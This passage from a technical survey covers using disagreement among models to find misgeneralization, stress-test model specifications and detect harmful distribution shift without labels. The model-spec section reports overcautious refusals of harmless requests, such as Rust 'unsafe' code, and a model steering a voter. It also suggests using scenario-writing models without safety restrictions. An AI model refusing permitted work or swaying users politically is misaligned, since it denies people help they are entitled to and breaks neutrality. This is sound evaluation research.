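This method suits images, sound and sensor readings. It is harder to apply to text, because one word can't be changed into another in small steps. It can also produce inputs that no user would send and no judge could label, like the unrecognizable characters that Baum and Lang's learner generated. Allowing only realistic changes reduces that problem.

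For text, developers can ask language models to write the inputs, which makes sense when they can describe the situations of interest but have few recorded examples. The results depend heavily on how they ask. In *CornerCase*, Singha, Qian and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to write test messages for internet software. The messages exposed 13 disagreements among five web servers when GPT-5 received a whole technical standard in one prompt, and 131 when it worked through the standard section by section. In the full procedure, GPT-5 first listed the rules in each section, then wrote messages that only just obeyed or only just broke each one. These messages exposed 297 disagreements. A developer could apply the same method to a refund policy by asking for requests made on the 30th and 31st days of a 30-day limit.

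### Scoring a disagreement

When there are more disagreements than people can judge, the developer needs a score to rank them. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, use two that apply when each model chooses from a fixed list of answers. Vote entropy depends only on the answers. If a share *rₖ* of the models gives answer *k*, it is

*H*_vote = −Σ*ₖ* *rₖ* log₂ *rₖ*

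The Jensen–Shannon divergence depends on the probabilities behind the answers. If *p*ₘ is the distribution that model *m* gives over the possible answers, *p̄* is the average of these distributions over all *M* models, and *H* is entropy, then

*D*_JS = *H*(*p̄*) − (1/*M*) Σₘ *H*(*p*ₘ)

In words, it is the uncertainty of the average prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual ones. Suppose four models decide whether to approve refund requests:

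| Request | Probability each model gives to "approve" | Vote entropy | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rude message about a broken lamp | 0.90, 0.90, 0.10, 0.10 | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| Vague message about a mark on a table | 0.55, 0.55, 0.45, 0.45 | 1 bit | 0.01 bits |
| Polite message about a late delivery | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.55 | 0 bits | 0.15 bits |

For the first request, the average probability is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each model's own distribution has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and the difference is 0.53 bits.

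Vote entropy ranks the first two requests equally, since both split the committee two to two. But on the lamp, two models are confident in one answer and two in the other, which suggests that the pairs follow different rules. On the table, all four are nearly undecided, and a label would mostly help to place a boundary, as with the half-lit tank pictures. The divergence also picks out the third request, where the votes are unanimous but one model is less confident.

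Neither score works directly on free text, because two models rarely produce the same wording even when they agree. One remedy is to have a judge grade each response on a scale and take the standard deviation of the grades. Another is cross-model perplexity, which measures how surprising one model's answer is to a second model. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, define it for an answer of *T* tokens (words or parts of words) as

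CMP = exp(−(1/*T*) Σₜ log *p*ᵥ(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎))

where *p*ᵥ is the probability that the second model gives to token *y*ₜ after reading the prompt *x* and the answer up to that point. If the second model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If it gives every token 0.01, the perplexity is 100. The second model only has to read the answer, which is much cheaper than writing its own.

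Gorbett and Jana tested how well this score separates wrong answers from right ones. They measured the probability that a random wrong answer scores higher than a random right one, which would be 0.5 by chance. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, cross-model perplexity averaged 0.73, while the first model's uncertainty about its own answer averaged 0.59. The advantage was smaller on school mathematics problems (0.62 against 0.58), and on trivia questions without a reference text, cross-model perplexity was slightly lower (0.75 against 0.78).

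The score is useful when the first model is confidently wrong and the second is not. When Qwen2.5-7B read Mistral-7B's answers to trivia questions that came with a reference text, the score achieved only 0.42, worse than chance, while Mistral's own uncertainty achieved 0.85. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to mistakes or gaps in knowledge that both models share. Cross-model perplexity can also be high just because the second model would have phrased the same answer differently.

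The models in these tests were small by current standards, with eight billion parameters or fewer. In pairs whose accuracy differed by more than five percentage points, having the second model answer and checking whether the two answers matched scored 0.90 on the mathematics problems, against 0.62 for cross-model perplexity. A developer with enough compute to have every member answer should therefore compare the answers directly when they are short. Cross-model perplexity is better suited to a first pass over millions of logged responses.

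A filter that predicts from a single model where others will differ could use even less computation. Ma, Han and colleagues tried this with image models in *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026). For each photograph, they listed the 50 training images that each model represented most similarly, and measured how much the lists overlapped. They then trained a small network to predict the overlap from one model's internal representation. The correlation between predicted and measured overlap was 0.71 to 0.75 on photographs from the same collection and 0.41 to 0.66 on nine other datasets, and it fell to 0.39 under heavy image noise. The filter is thus least reliable on unfamiliar inputs, which a search for misgeneralization most needs to cover.

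Differences in representation are also only weakly correlated with mistakes. The rank correlation with a classifier's error averaged only 0.21 for predicted disagreement and was 0.18 for measured disagreement. If a model has discarded a feature altogether, as the CoinRun agent seems to have done with the coin, its representation may contain little information for predicting disagreement.

### Stress-testing model specifications

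Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, ran a large search with scenarios that language models wrote. They were looking for problems in model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. They worked as follows:

1. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that earlier researchers had extracted from conversations with Claude models.
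2. Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 wrote a user request for each pair that forced a choice between the two values. They also wrote two slanted versions, in which the user leaned heavily towards one value or the other. After the researchers removed refusals and incomplete attempts, over 410,000 scenarios remained.
3. Twelve models answered them: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.
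4. For each value in a scenario, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible responses, from extreme opposition (0) to extreme favour (6). A model then matched each actual response to the nearest description. Asking directly for a number had often given inconsistent results.

In one scenario, a user who is about to address their company's board wants a paragraph stating, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve the company's IT costs.

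For a scenario *x* and a set of models *M*, the disagreement score is the larger of two standard deviations, one for each value:

*D*(*x*, *M*) = max over *v* ∈ {*v*₁, *v*₂} of SD({*rᵢᵛ* : *i* ∈ *M*})

Here *rᵢᵛ* is the grade of model *i*'s response on value *v*. Zhang and colleagues counted a score of 1.5 or more as high disagreement. A standard deviation can't exceed half the distance between the highest and lowest grades, so those grades must be at least three points apart to reach this threshold. For example, six models graded 1 and six graded 4 would reach it exactly.

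A single dissenting model seldom raises the standard deviation enough to count as disagreement. If eleven models score 6 and one scores 1, the standard deviation is only 1.38, so a lone dissenter counts only if it scores at the opposite end of the scale. This matters because misgeneralization may affect just one model. Zhang and colleagues used a separate rule to find such cases, selecting responses that scored at least four points away from those of at least nine other models. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the most of these outliers. Grok 4, for example, told an undecided voter to choose Kamala Harris, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused requests that other models treated as harmless.

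Some of the disagreements seem to come from unintended rules. In one case, a user asked for a code snippet with "unsafe" types in Rust, a programming language in which "unsafe" is an ordinary technical term. Larger models refused and smaller ones complied. This would happen if the larger models had learned to react to alarming words, but rewording the request would be a better test of that explanation.

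To find out whether disagreement pointed to wider problems, the researchers checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. Three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) assessed each answer, and the researchers flagged it if a majority called it non-compliant or ambiguous. They sampled 1,000 scenarios from each of three sets:

| Scenarios | No answer flagged | Some flagged | All five flagged |
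|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 22.8% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 57.1% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 77.0% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues concentrate on the last column. They argue that if a specification is clear, more varied answers are more likely to include an acceptable one, so when varied answers all fail, the specification is probably contradictory or vague. They also grouped scenarios by how much the OpenAI models disagreed. The share of scenarios in which all five models were flagged rose from 0.7% at low disagreement to 9.7% at high disagreement.

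The middle column is more useful to a developer looking for misgeneralization, because the comparison there separates an acceptable answer from an unacceptable one. Part of the increase is unavoidable, since varied answers are bound to receive more varied verdicts than near-identical ones. Even so, if the judges are right, about three quarters of the scenarios that split the OpenAI models contain at least one acceptable answer and at least one unacceptable answer.

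### How far to trust the flags

The three judges often disagreed. Of 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48%, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged about 36%. On average, any two judges agreed on 72% of answers. If they had flagged answers at random at the same overall rate of 40%, they would have agreed on 52% (0.4² + 0.6²). Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is therefore (0.72 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.42.

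Zhang and colleagues found that most of these conflicts came from different readings of the specification. One user asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The o3 model rated the answer acceptable because it contained nothing false, but Claude 4 Sonnet flagged it as inaccurate because it left out established science.

The absolute failure rates therefore depend heavily on how the researchers combine the verdicts. At high disagreement, all five models failed in 9.7% of scenarios by majority vote, but in 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough to flag an answer. The upward trend is more reliable than either figure, but it has more than one possible explanation. An extreme user demand may both divide the models and make every answer easier to fault, even if the specification is clear. The judges may also share biases, and one of them, o3, judged its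 own answers as well as those of other models.

Zhang and colleagues show that flagged scenarios are more common where models disagree. They don't report how many occur elsewhere, but their counts allow a rough estimate. All five OpenAI models probably fail in about 1.1% of all scenarios and about 3.6% of those that split all twelve models.

| High-disagreement scenarios | All scenarios | Estimated share of all-five failures inside the set |
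|---|---|---|
| 43,960 | 410,000 | 35% |
| 70,000 | 410,000 | 56% |
| 70,000 | 300,000 | 76% |

The first row is probably too low, because the researchers had removed near-duplicates from the 43,960 but not from the 410,000. The other rows use their overall count of just over 70,000, which they report for the 300,000 scenarios distinct enough to draw different behaviour from the models. All three rows depend on the 1.1%, which is only 11 scenarios in the sample. Still, the calculation suggests that between a quarter and two thirds of these failures are outside the high-disagreement set.

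In one example of such a failure, a user requested an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, and all the OpenAI models refused. The judges flagged every refusal because, under the specification, models should present views from any point on the spectrum of opinion and no topic is off limits. The specification also includes a similar example about a tobacco company, in which the model should help without moralizing. Others might defend the refusals, since the specification also requires factual accuracy. Whichever reading is right, comparing these models would not have raised the question, because they all refused.

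Refusals and incomplete attempts removed up to 40,000 of the 450,000 scenarios requested (three for each of 150,000 pairs). Zhang and colleagues say that real biological and chemical dangers are underrepresented because the safeguards on the models writing the scenarios blocked many of the riskiest requests. A developer who wants to test a model on those topics needs human experts or a scenario-writing model without the same restrictions.

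### Disagreement between programs

Software engineers use the same idea to find bugs. In differential testing, they give the same input to several programs that should follow the same specification. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) states that different outputs mean at least one program has a bug. This is true only if the specification allows just one output for that input.

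Singha and colleagues found many cases where it doesn't. They ran their GPT-5 tests on 38 programs that implement five internet protocols, including those for web pages and email.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Test messages | 2,026 |
| Messages on which programs differed | 1,059 |
| Differences that a language model rated as likely problems | 218 |
| Remaining after grouping by the rule they tested | 144 |
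| Reports to developers | 42 |
| Reports that developers had acknowledged as bugs | 26 |

People inspected the 144 and discarded those that reflected design choices, adjustable settings or points on which the standard doesn't require one particular behaviour. They also combined related differences into single reports, and some reports were still awaiting a reply, so more than 26 of the 1,059 differences may have involved a bug. Singha and colleagues say that with language models writing the tests, the bottleneck moved to checking and understanding the results.

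A written rule makes this checking much easier. The email standard forbids a sender to start a second message before finishing or cancelling the first. Most servers in the test rejected such an attempt, but one, Mailpit, accepted it. This violated the standard, and Mailpit's developers fixed the bug. If the standard had not covered this case, the majority's behaviour would not have proved that Mailpit was wrong.

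### Error, ambiguity or taste

The same problem arises with models, whose instructions are usually less exact than an internet standard. Adjudication is the step in which people or other trusted judges decide which output is right. They also have to consider whether there is a right output at all. Suppose a shop's policy promises refunds for damaged goods:

- If a lamp arrives broken and one model refuses the refund because the customer is rude, that model has made an error.
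- If the lamp has a faint scratch on its base, the instruction is ambiguous, because the policy doesn't define damage.
- If two models both approve the refund, one with a long apology and the other in a single sentence, the difference is a matter of taste.

The proportions vary with the task. *Doc2CI* (2026) examined how language models write configuration files, which tell a computer how to build and test software. Across 385 files, it attributed 77.1% of 560 discrepancies with the task or reference to the model, 15.0% to an unclear description or unsuitable reference, and 7.9% to acceptable variation. A second researcher independently reassessed 77 of the files and largely agreed about which were usable. These files either run or don't, so their errors are probably easier to recognize than errors in advice or moral reasoning.

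Treating an ambiguous case as an error can do harm. If the judge has to pick one answer, the label is partly arbitrary and adds noise. The following procedure sorts disagreements before anyone turns them into labels:

1. Run each model again on the same input. If two runs of one model differ as often as two models do, the difference is probably chance.
2. Use a mechanical check where there is one. Run the code, do the sum, or look up the written rule.
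3. Otherwise, show the outputs without the models' names to at least three people who know the task. Have them judge separately, and let them answer "both are acceptable" or "the instructions don't settle this".
4. If they agree that an output is wrong, record an error. Then change one feature of the input at a time, such as the customer's tone, to find out which rule produced it.
5. If they accept both outputs, record a matter of taste and don't use the case as a label.
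6. If they disagree or say that the instructions don't settle it, rewrite the instructions and ask new people. If these people agree, the old wording was at fault, and the developer should rerun the models with the new one. If they are still divided, whoever is responsible for the specification has to choose an answer or allow several.

Repeating a test matters for judges as well as for the models under test. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) used a model to judge whether database code kept its meaning after translation. The judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even at the setting meant to minimize randomness. The paper also illustrates the value of a mechanical check. Comparing 216 pieces of translated code with the behaviour of the original database showed that only 108 were correct.

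The extra options in step 3 keep people from inventing a preference, and they matter for models too. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models which of two values mattered more. When the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends", they did so in 48% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model. A forced choice would have turned these answers into apparent preferences, so two models with no preference could have seemed to disagree.

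Step 6 can make a large difference. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had people and models classify political texts. One task was to decide whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics. With the original instructions, agreement among three human coders was 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.64 after the researchers added clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the people, but two of the smallest did worse with the longer instructions. Nakamura and colleagues recommend leaving out models that agree with people much less than people agree with one another, because those models' disagreement may only show that they can't follow the instructions.

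No procedure can recover an intention that nobody has stated, such as whether the agent in Langosco and colleagues' maze should have followed colour or shape.

### Whether models split where people do

If models disagreed mainly where people do, their disagreement would be an easy way to find unclear instructions. Nakamura and colleagues found good evidence that models do this when labeling text. They used 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, with 13 language models and three human coders, who were the researchers themselves. They measured disagreement among the models as 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of models that apply a label. As in query by committee, this is the chance that two models drawn at random give different answers.

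| | Average model disagreement where the coders agreed | Where they were divided |
|---|---|---|
| Seven studies with higher human agreement | 0.075 | 0.250 |
| Seven studies with lower human agreement | 0.085 | 0.239 |

The models were about three times as likely to disagree on texts that also divided people. A separate group of 165 crowd workers also disagreed more on the texts that split the models.

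But the relation is weaker in the other direction, because models often agree where people don't. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared 18 models with people who had highlighted sentences in web documents for their own purposes. After correcting for sentence position and length, it found that the median pair of models agreed 2.3 times as much as two readers did. Some of the gap may be because the models all received the same instruction and the readers received none. For the pair studied most closely, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, the gap halved when the researchers sampled the models' choices in the same way as the readers'.

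Image classifiers reflect even less of the human disagreement. Singh and Pakrashi compared eight of them with human labels on 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles. On 50.4% of the photographs, the models were unanimous but the people were not. This figure overstates the problem, since about 50 people labelled each photograph and a single stray vote counted as disagreement. Only eight of these 5,044 photographs were mislabelled by most of the models. On pictures of facial expressions, which are harder to classify, the models were unanimous on 46% of the images that divided people, and most of the models gave the wrong label on 103 of those 1,195 images. The models were trained on a single label per image, so their training data contained no information about human disagreement.

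A split among capable models is therefore a reason to check the instructions, but unanimity is poor evidence that the instructions are clear. Nakamura and colleagues account for this when estimating a rate, such as how often a model fails. They calculate the rate twice, once counting every ambiguous case as 0 and once as 1. Disagreement among models gives a first estimate of which cases are ambiguous, and people correct it by checking a random sample.

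Suppose a committee splits on 600 of 10,000 requests, and people check a random 500 of the 10,000. They find 15 ambiguous requests on which the models agreed and five clear ones on which the models split. That is a net undercount of 10 in 500, or 200 in 10,000, so the estimate rises to 800 ambiguous requests. If the model fails on 100 clear requests, its failure rate is between 1% and 9%, depending on how many of the ambiguous requests count as failures. The developer would have to clarify the instructions to narrow that range, because more votes on the same wording wouldn't make the 800 requests any less ambiguous.

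## Testing for harmful shift on unlabelled deployment data

Sometimes a team has to decide whether to release a model when it has a sample of inputs from the new setting but nobody to label them. For example, a hospital might have a few hundred tissue images from a scanner that its cancer classifier has never seen. The hospital may want to know how many of these images the classifier gets wrong, or only whether it does worse on them than on familiar images. Detecting a decline is easier than estimating the error rate, because it requires only a comparison with familiar images.

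### When disagreement equals error

In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice on the same data with different random seeds, then counted how often the two copies disagreed on unlabelled test images. If each copy misclassifies a fraction ε of images, their disagreement rate could be anywhere from 0 (if they make identical mistakes) to 2ε (if they never err on the same image). The observed rate was close to ε. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, copies with different starting weights had an average error rate of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of images.

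Jiang and colleagues explain this by calibration. Imagine training a great many copies, and consider all the inputs that a fraction *q* of the copies label "cancer". The ensemble is calibrated if, for every *q*, a fraction *q* of those inputs really do show cancer. Two rates then coincide:

- Two random copies disagree when one says "cancer" and the other doesn't, which has probability *q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)*q* = 2*q*(1 − *q*).
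- A random copy misses the cancer with probability 1 − *q* on the inputs that show it, and reports it wrongly with probability *q* on the rest. Its error rate is *q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)*q*, which is again 2*q*(1 − *q*).

In a calibrated ensemble, the truth behaves like one more copy. Freund and colleagues needed a similar assumption for query by committee, and shared errors violate it. Suppose the copies make the same mistake on a fraction *s* of the new inputs, and are calibrated on the rest, where they disagree at rate *d*. Then

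disagreement = (1 − *s*)*d*

error = (1 − *s*)*d* + *s*

If *d* is 10% and *s* rises from zero to 30%, the disagreement rate falls from 10% to 7% while the error rate rises from 10% to 37%. In D'Amour and colleagues' results on ObjectNet, copies of both ResNet-50 and BiT were also wrong much more often than they disagreed.

The equality still holds under some shifts. Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers on one of four styles of picture (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and tested them on the others. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched error in all but three of the twelve combinations. The exceptions were photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches, and sketches to photographs.

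A team can't tell in advance whether its case is an exception. The gap between disagreement and error is at most the ensemble's calibration error, but measuring calibration error on the new data requires labels, and a team with labels could measure the error rate directly. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the approach circular for this reason, and Jiang and colleagues added the caveat to the final version of their paper. When Kirsch and Gal tested 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, calibration got worse as disagreement increased, and worse again on photographs from another source. They point out that the expected disagreement rate is the ensemble's own prediction of its error, so it is only as reliable as the ensemble's confidence.

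### Agreement on the line

A larger collection of models allows a better estimate. Earlier research had found that when many models move to a new dataset, their new accuracies often lie close to a straight line against their old ones, after the same Φ⁻¹ transformation that Mukherjee and colleagues used for unsafe answers. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, discovered that the rates at which pairs of neural networks agree often lie on nearly the same line:

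Φ⁻¹(agreement on new data) ≈ *a* Φ⁻¹(agreement on familiar data) + *b*

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) ≈ *a* Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + *b*

A team can fit *a* and *b* to the agreement rates without labels, then use them to estimate a model's accuracy on new data from its accuracy on familiar data. For satellite images from later years and other regions, the fit to agreement rates gave *a* = 0.954 and *b* = −0.121. With these values, a model with 60% accuracy on familiar images has a predicted accuracy of 54.8% on the new ones. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 53.1%.

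A refined version of the method also uses each model's own agreement rates. Its accuracy estimates for these images were off by an average of 1.3 percentage points, compared with 9.0 when plain disagreement was treated as the error rate. The team needs at least three models, but they can be snapshots from a single training run.

The method also comes with a partial check, because in the data of Baek and colleagues, accuracies lay on a line exactly when agreement rates did. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, agreement rates were widely scattered and the accuracy estimates were off by an average of 5.5 points. But the match between the two lines has only been observed, and it has no accepted explanation. It also seems to be specific to neural networks, since the slopes differ for other kinds of model, such as random forests.

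### A bound from a deliberate opponent

An estimate that is right on average can still be far too optimistic about the one shift a team faces. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, therefore look for an upper limit on the error rate. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model *h* on familiar data and to contradict it on the new sample. The disagreement discrepancy between *h* and a critic *c* is

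Δ(*h*, *c*) = (disagreement on new data) − (disagreement on familiar data)

If the true labels took the critic's place, disagreement with them would simply be error. The model's new error rate is therefore exactly its familiar error rate plus Δ(*h*, truth). Nobody knows Δ(*h*, truth), but if the critic's discrepancy is at least as large, then

new error ≤ familiar error + Δ(*h*, *c*) + sampling error

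The assumption is that the model's error rate rises no more between the familiar and new data than its rate of disagreement with the best critic the search can find. Suppose a model errs on 5% of familiar inputs, and its critic disagrees with it on 2% of those and 22% of the new ones. The discrepancy is 20 points, so the new error rate is at most 25% plus the sampling term. With 5,000 inputs from each source and 99% confidence, that term adds 4.8 points. With only 68 new inputs, the size of the smallest test sets in the experiments, it adds at least 18.

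Like the rivals in Rejectron, an unrestricted critic could contradict the model on every new input and make the bound useless. Rosenfeld and Garg restrict it to linear functions of either the network's internal features or its final output scores. They tested both versions on eleven image collections, against estimators based on a single model's confidence:

| Method | Shifts on which it did not understate the error | Average distance from the true error |
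|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12% | 10.6 points |
| Share of inputs above a confidence threshold | 30% | 6.7 points |
| Bound, critic uses output scores | 99% | 15.0 points |
| Bound, critic uses internal features | 100% | 28.1 points |

The table leaves out networks trained to represent familiar and new inputs similarly. This training makes it hard for a critic to treat the two differently, and the version based on output scores held for only 75% of shifts on those networks.

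A shortcut can have the same effect. In Shah and colleagues' pictures of a digit above a vehicle, the networks used only the digit. Suppose the intended label is the vehicle, and the new sample pairs digits and vehicles at random. The network's output scores then depend only on the digits, which look the same in both samples, so a critic working from those scores can't disagree with the network more often on the new sample. The bound therefore stays near zero even though the network is wrong half the time. The eleven collections didn't include standard shortcut tests such as Waterbirds or CelebA, so the 99% is weak evidence about such failures.

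### Where error estimates hold

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten label-free estimators on 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets. One was agreement on the line. Others use a single model's confidence or how evenly it spreads its answers over the classes. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) studies both of these signals. *ODP-Bench* leaves out methods that train additional models, so it did not test the critic.

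For each dataset, Yu and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the models' predicted and actual performance, and called an estimator effective if the correlation exceeded 0.7. Agreement on the line was effective on 20 of the 29 datasets, more than any other estimator. It did best on artificially corrupted images, with a correlation of 0.99 on corrupted CIFAR-10. But the correlation was only 0.47 on Waterbirds, 0.16 on CelebA and −0.53 on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. On Camelyon17 it was −0.64, so a team that chose the model with the highest predicted accuracy would tend to get one of the least accurate.

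Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert each test models on a subgroup for which a shortcut learned in training gives the wrong answer. In CelebA, most blond people in the training photographs are women, and the models confidently label blond men as not blond. To check whether small size alone makes a subgroup difficult, Yu and colleagues divided another dataset by type of object, which created subgroups without a shortcut. The correlation for agreement stayed between 0.68 and 0.92. Shortcuts therefore seem to be the main cause of the failures, which makes these estimates least reliable for the misgeneralization a team most needs to find.

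High correlation doesn't ensure an accurate estimate either, because an estimator can rank every model correctly while overstating the accuracy of all of them.

### Detectron: comparing with familiar data

A team that only wants to know whether a shift is harmful can use Detectron, a test that Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) describe in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*. It turns Rejectron's search for rivals into a practical procedure:

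1. Take the model, its training data and a small sample of new inputs.
2. Train another classifier of the same type to stay correct on the training data and contradict the model on the new sample. Weight the two aims so that contradicting the model on the entire sample is worth less than one correct training answer.
3. Set aside the new inputs on which it succeeded, and train the next classifier on the remainder. Stop after five classifiers, and record the share of the sample on which at least one of them contradicted the model.
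4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on 100 samples of the same size from held-out familiar data.
5. Raise an alarm if the share for the new sample is higher than for 95% of the familiar ones.

Flexible networks can learn to contradict a model on almost anything. The test still works with them because steps 4 and 5 check whether contradiction is easier on the new sample. Training must stop early, because after enough training the classifiers contradict the model everywhere on both kinds of data and the difference disappears.

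For example, a model might have learned to tell cows from camels by the background. A classifier that uses the animal instead can disagree with it on a new sample of cows on sand. Disagreement is harder on familiar pictures, because the two rules give the same answers there. As with Rejectron, an alarm doesn't show which rule is right, so a person still has to decide.

In 2022, Detectron greatly improved the detection of shift from very small samples. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it detected the shift in Camelyon17 from ten images of a new hospital 97% of the time, compared with 42% for the best earlier method. A variant that measures how uncertain the combined classifiers are did better on tabular data about heart-disease patients, detecting the shift in every sample of 50.

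### Monitoring without the training data

Detectron needs a round of training for every new sample. It also needs the training data, and hospitals may not be allowed to keep patient records for this purpose. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) removes both requirements with a method called D3M. The network's last layer produces a probability distribution over its output scores instead of one fixed set. Drawing from this distribution gives many slightly different sets of predictions, which serve as a committee that takes little compute.

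Before release, the team draws such predictions for many batches of familiar inputs. For each batch, it records the highest rate at which any set of predictions disagrees with the network's average prediction. After release, it does the same for each incoming batch, without further training, and raises an alarm if the rate is unusually high.

| Shift | Detectron, samples of 10 / 20 / 50 | D3M, samples of 10 / 20 / 50 |
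|---|---|---|
| Heart patients from other hospitals | 24% / 57% / 82% | 38% / 25% / 69% |
| Newly collected CIFAR-10 photographs | 37% / 54% / 83% | 40% / 45% / 74% |
| Tissue images from a new hospital | 97% / 100% / 96% | 89% / 93% / 99% |

These are the percentages of samples in which each method detected the shift, with Detectron in its basic version. Detection was easier for D3M because its test allowed 10% false alarms, compared with 5% for Detectron. D3M's results on the heart data also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for samples of 50.

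The advantage of D3M is clearer on hospital records. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on admissions before 2018 to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days. Its performance barely changed on later admissions, and D3M raised few alarms. They also trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with progressively more older patients. Performance fell, and both D3M and the other methods they tried detected the change.

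### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models are networks pretrained on millions of synthetic tables. They read a new table of labelled examples and predict the missing labels without training on that table. Their users can't practically train a second copy, so *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) introduces CALD, a test that briefly adjusts only the model's output layers.

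CALD trains these layers for 50 steps to stay correct on the anchor, a fixed set of labelled familiar examples, while contradicting the model's original predictions on a batch of 128 unlabelled inputs. It then measures the loss on the anchor. This loss ends up lower when the batch has shifted than when it is familiar, because contradicting the original predictions on shifted inputs interferes less with staying correct on the anchor. CALD raises an alarm when the loss is lower than in about 95% of 50 trial runs on familiar batches.

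The researchers tested it on 14 shifts and two foundation models, TabPFN and TabICL. They called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points. Selected results were:

| Shift | Fall in accuracy | Alarms with TabPFN | Alarms with TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 11.6 points | 46% | 99% |
| Tissue images | 8.9 points | 19% | 100% |
| Heart patients | 15.6 points | 71% | 71% |
| Bank marketing | 4.4 points | 98% | 100% |
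| Hospital readmission of diabetics | none (rose 2.3 points) | 92% | 100% |
| Adult income | none (rose 9.4 points) | 0% | 0% |

With TabICL, CALD detected six of the seven harmful shifts at least 99% of the time. Its success on Waterbirds is encouraging because that shift involves a shortcut. For Waterbirds, the model received features from a general-purpose image network, which can represent both bird and background. Many of the 15 other methods also detected harmful shifts well, but most raised more alarms than CALD on harmless ones.

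CALD still raised alarms in nearly every test on the bank and diabetes data. Nguyen and colleagues prove that some such mistakes are unavoidable for a monitor of this kind. Accuracy changes only if inputs that the model gets wrong become more or less common, and a monitor can't identify those inputs without labels. Their guarantee limits false alarms to about 7% when nothing has shifted, but doesn't cover harmless shifts. It also requires a learning rate fixed in advance, whereas the table reports results for rates chosen using known shifted data. A fixed rate gave similar average performance. Their proof that the anchor loss falls more under a shift applies only to severe shifts, and the condition it relies on did not hold on any of the ten datasets where they checked it.

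Rahul Krishnan of the University of Toronto co-authored the Detectron, D3M and CALD papers, so trials by other groups would add more evidence than another result from his group.

### What a pass means

If a Detectron-style test raises no alarm, training the classifiers to disagree produced no more disagreement on this sample than on familiar data. The model may be sound on this sample, but the search for disagreement may also have been too weak, or the class of models too simple to contain the intended rule.

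A pass is also weak evidence about rare inputs. If one input in 1,000 triggers a failure, a sample of 50 has only a 5% chance of containing one. Even then the test would probably miss it. Suppose the classifiers normally contradict the model on 10% of familiar inputs, or five in a sample of 50. Chance variation will often produce as many as eight, so one extra contradiction goes unnoticed. If disagreements were independent and the classifiers contradicted the model on every failing input, the team would need about 300,000 inputs for an even chance of an alarm.

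The disputed inputs are worth keeping even when the test detects no harmful shift. Ginsberg and colleagues found that the model was more accurate on the inputs left after their classifiers removed the disputed ones. A team that can get a few labels should have people judge the disputed inputs, along with a random sample of the agreed ones to look for errors the models share.

Most of this evidence comes from models that choose from a fixed list of answers. Of the 29 datasets in ODP-Bench, 27 contain images and two contain text to classify. A language model that writes freely can produce a different answer just by rewording an earlier one, so Detectron's second step would need a way to judge during training whether two answers differ in meaning. For agents, a sample collected while an older agent was deployed also may not contain the situations that the new agent's actions will lead to.

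## What agreement hides and how to audit it

How often two models share an error depends on each model's error rate and on how far their errors coincide.

Let *E*₁ be 1 when the first model is wrong and 0 when it is right, and let *E*₂ do the same for the second. The models err at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the joint error rate *J* is the probability that both are wrong on the same input. The covariance of *E*₁ and *E*₂ is *J* − *p*₁*p*₂. Dividing it by the product of their standard deviations gives the error correlation ρ. An indicator that equals 1 with probability *p* has standard deviation √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so

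*J* = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

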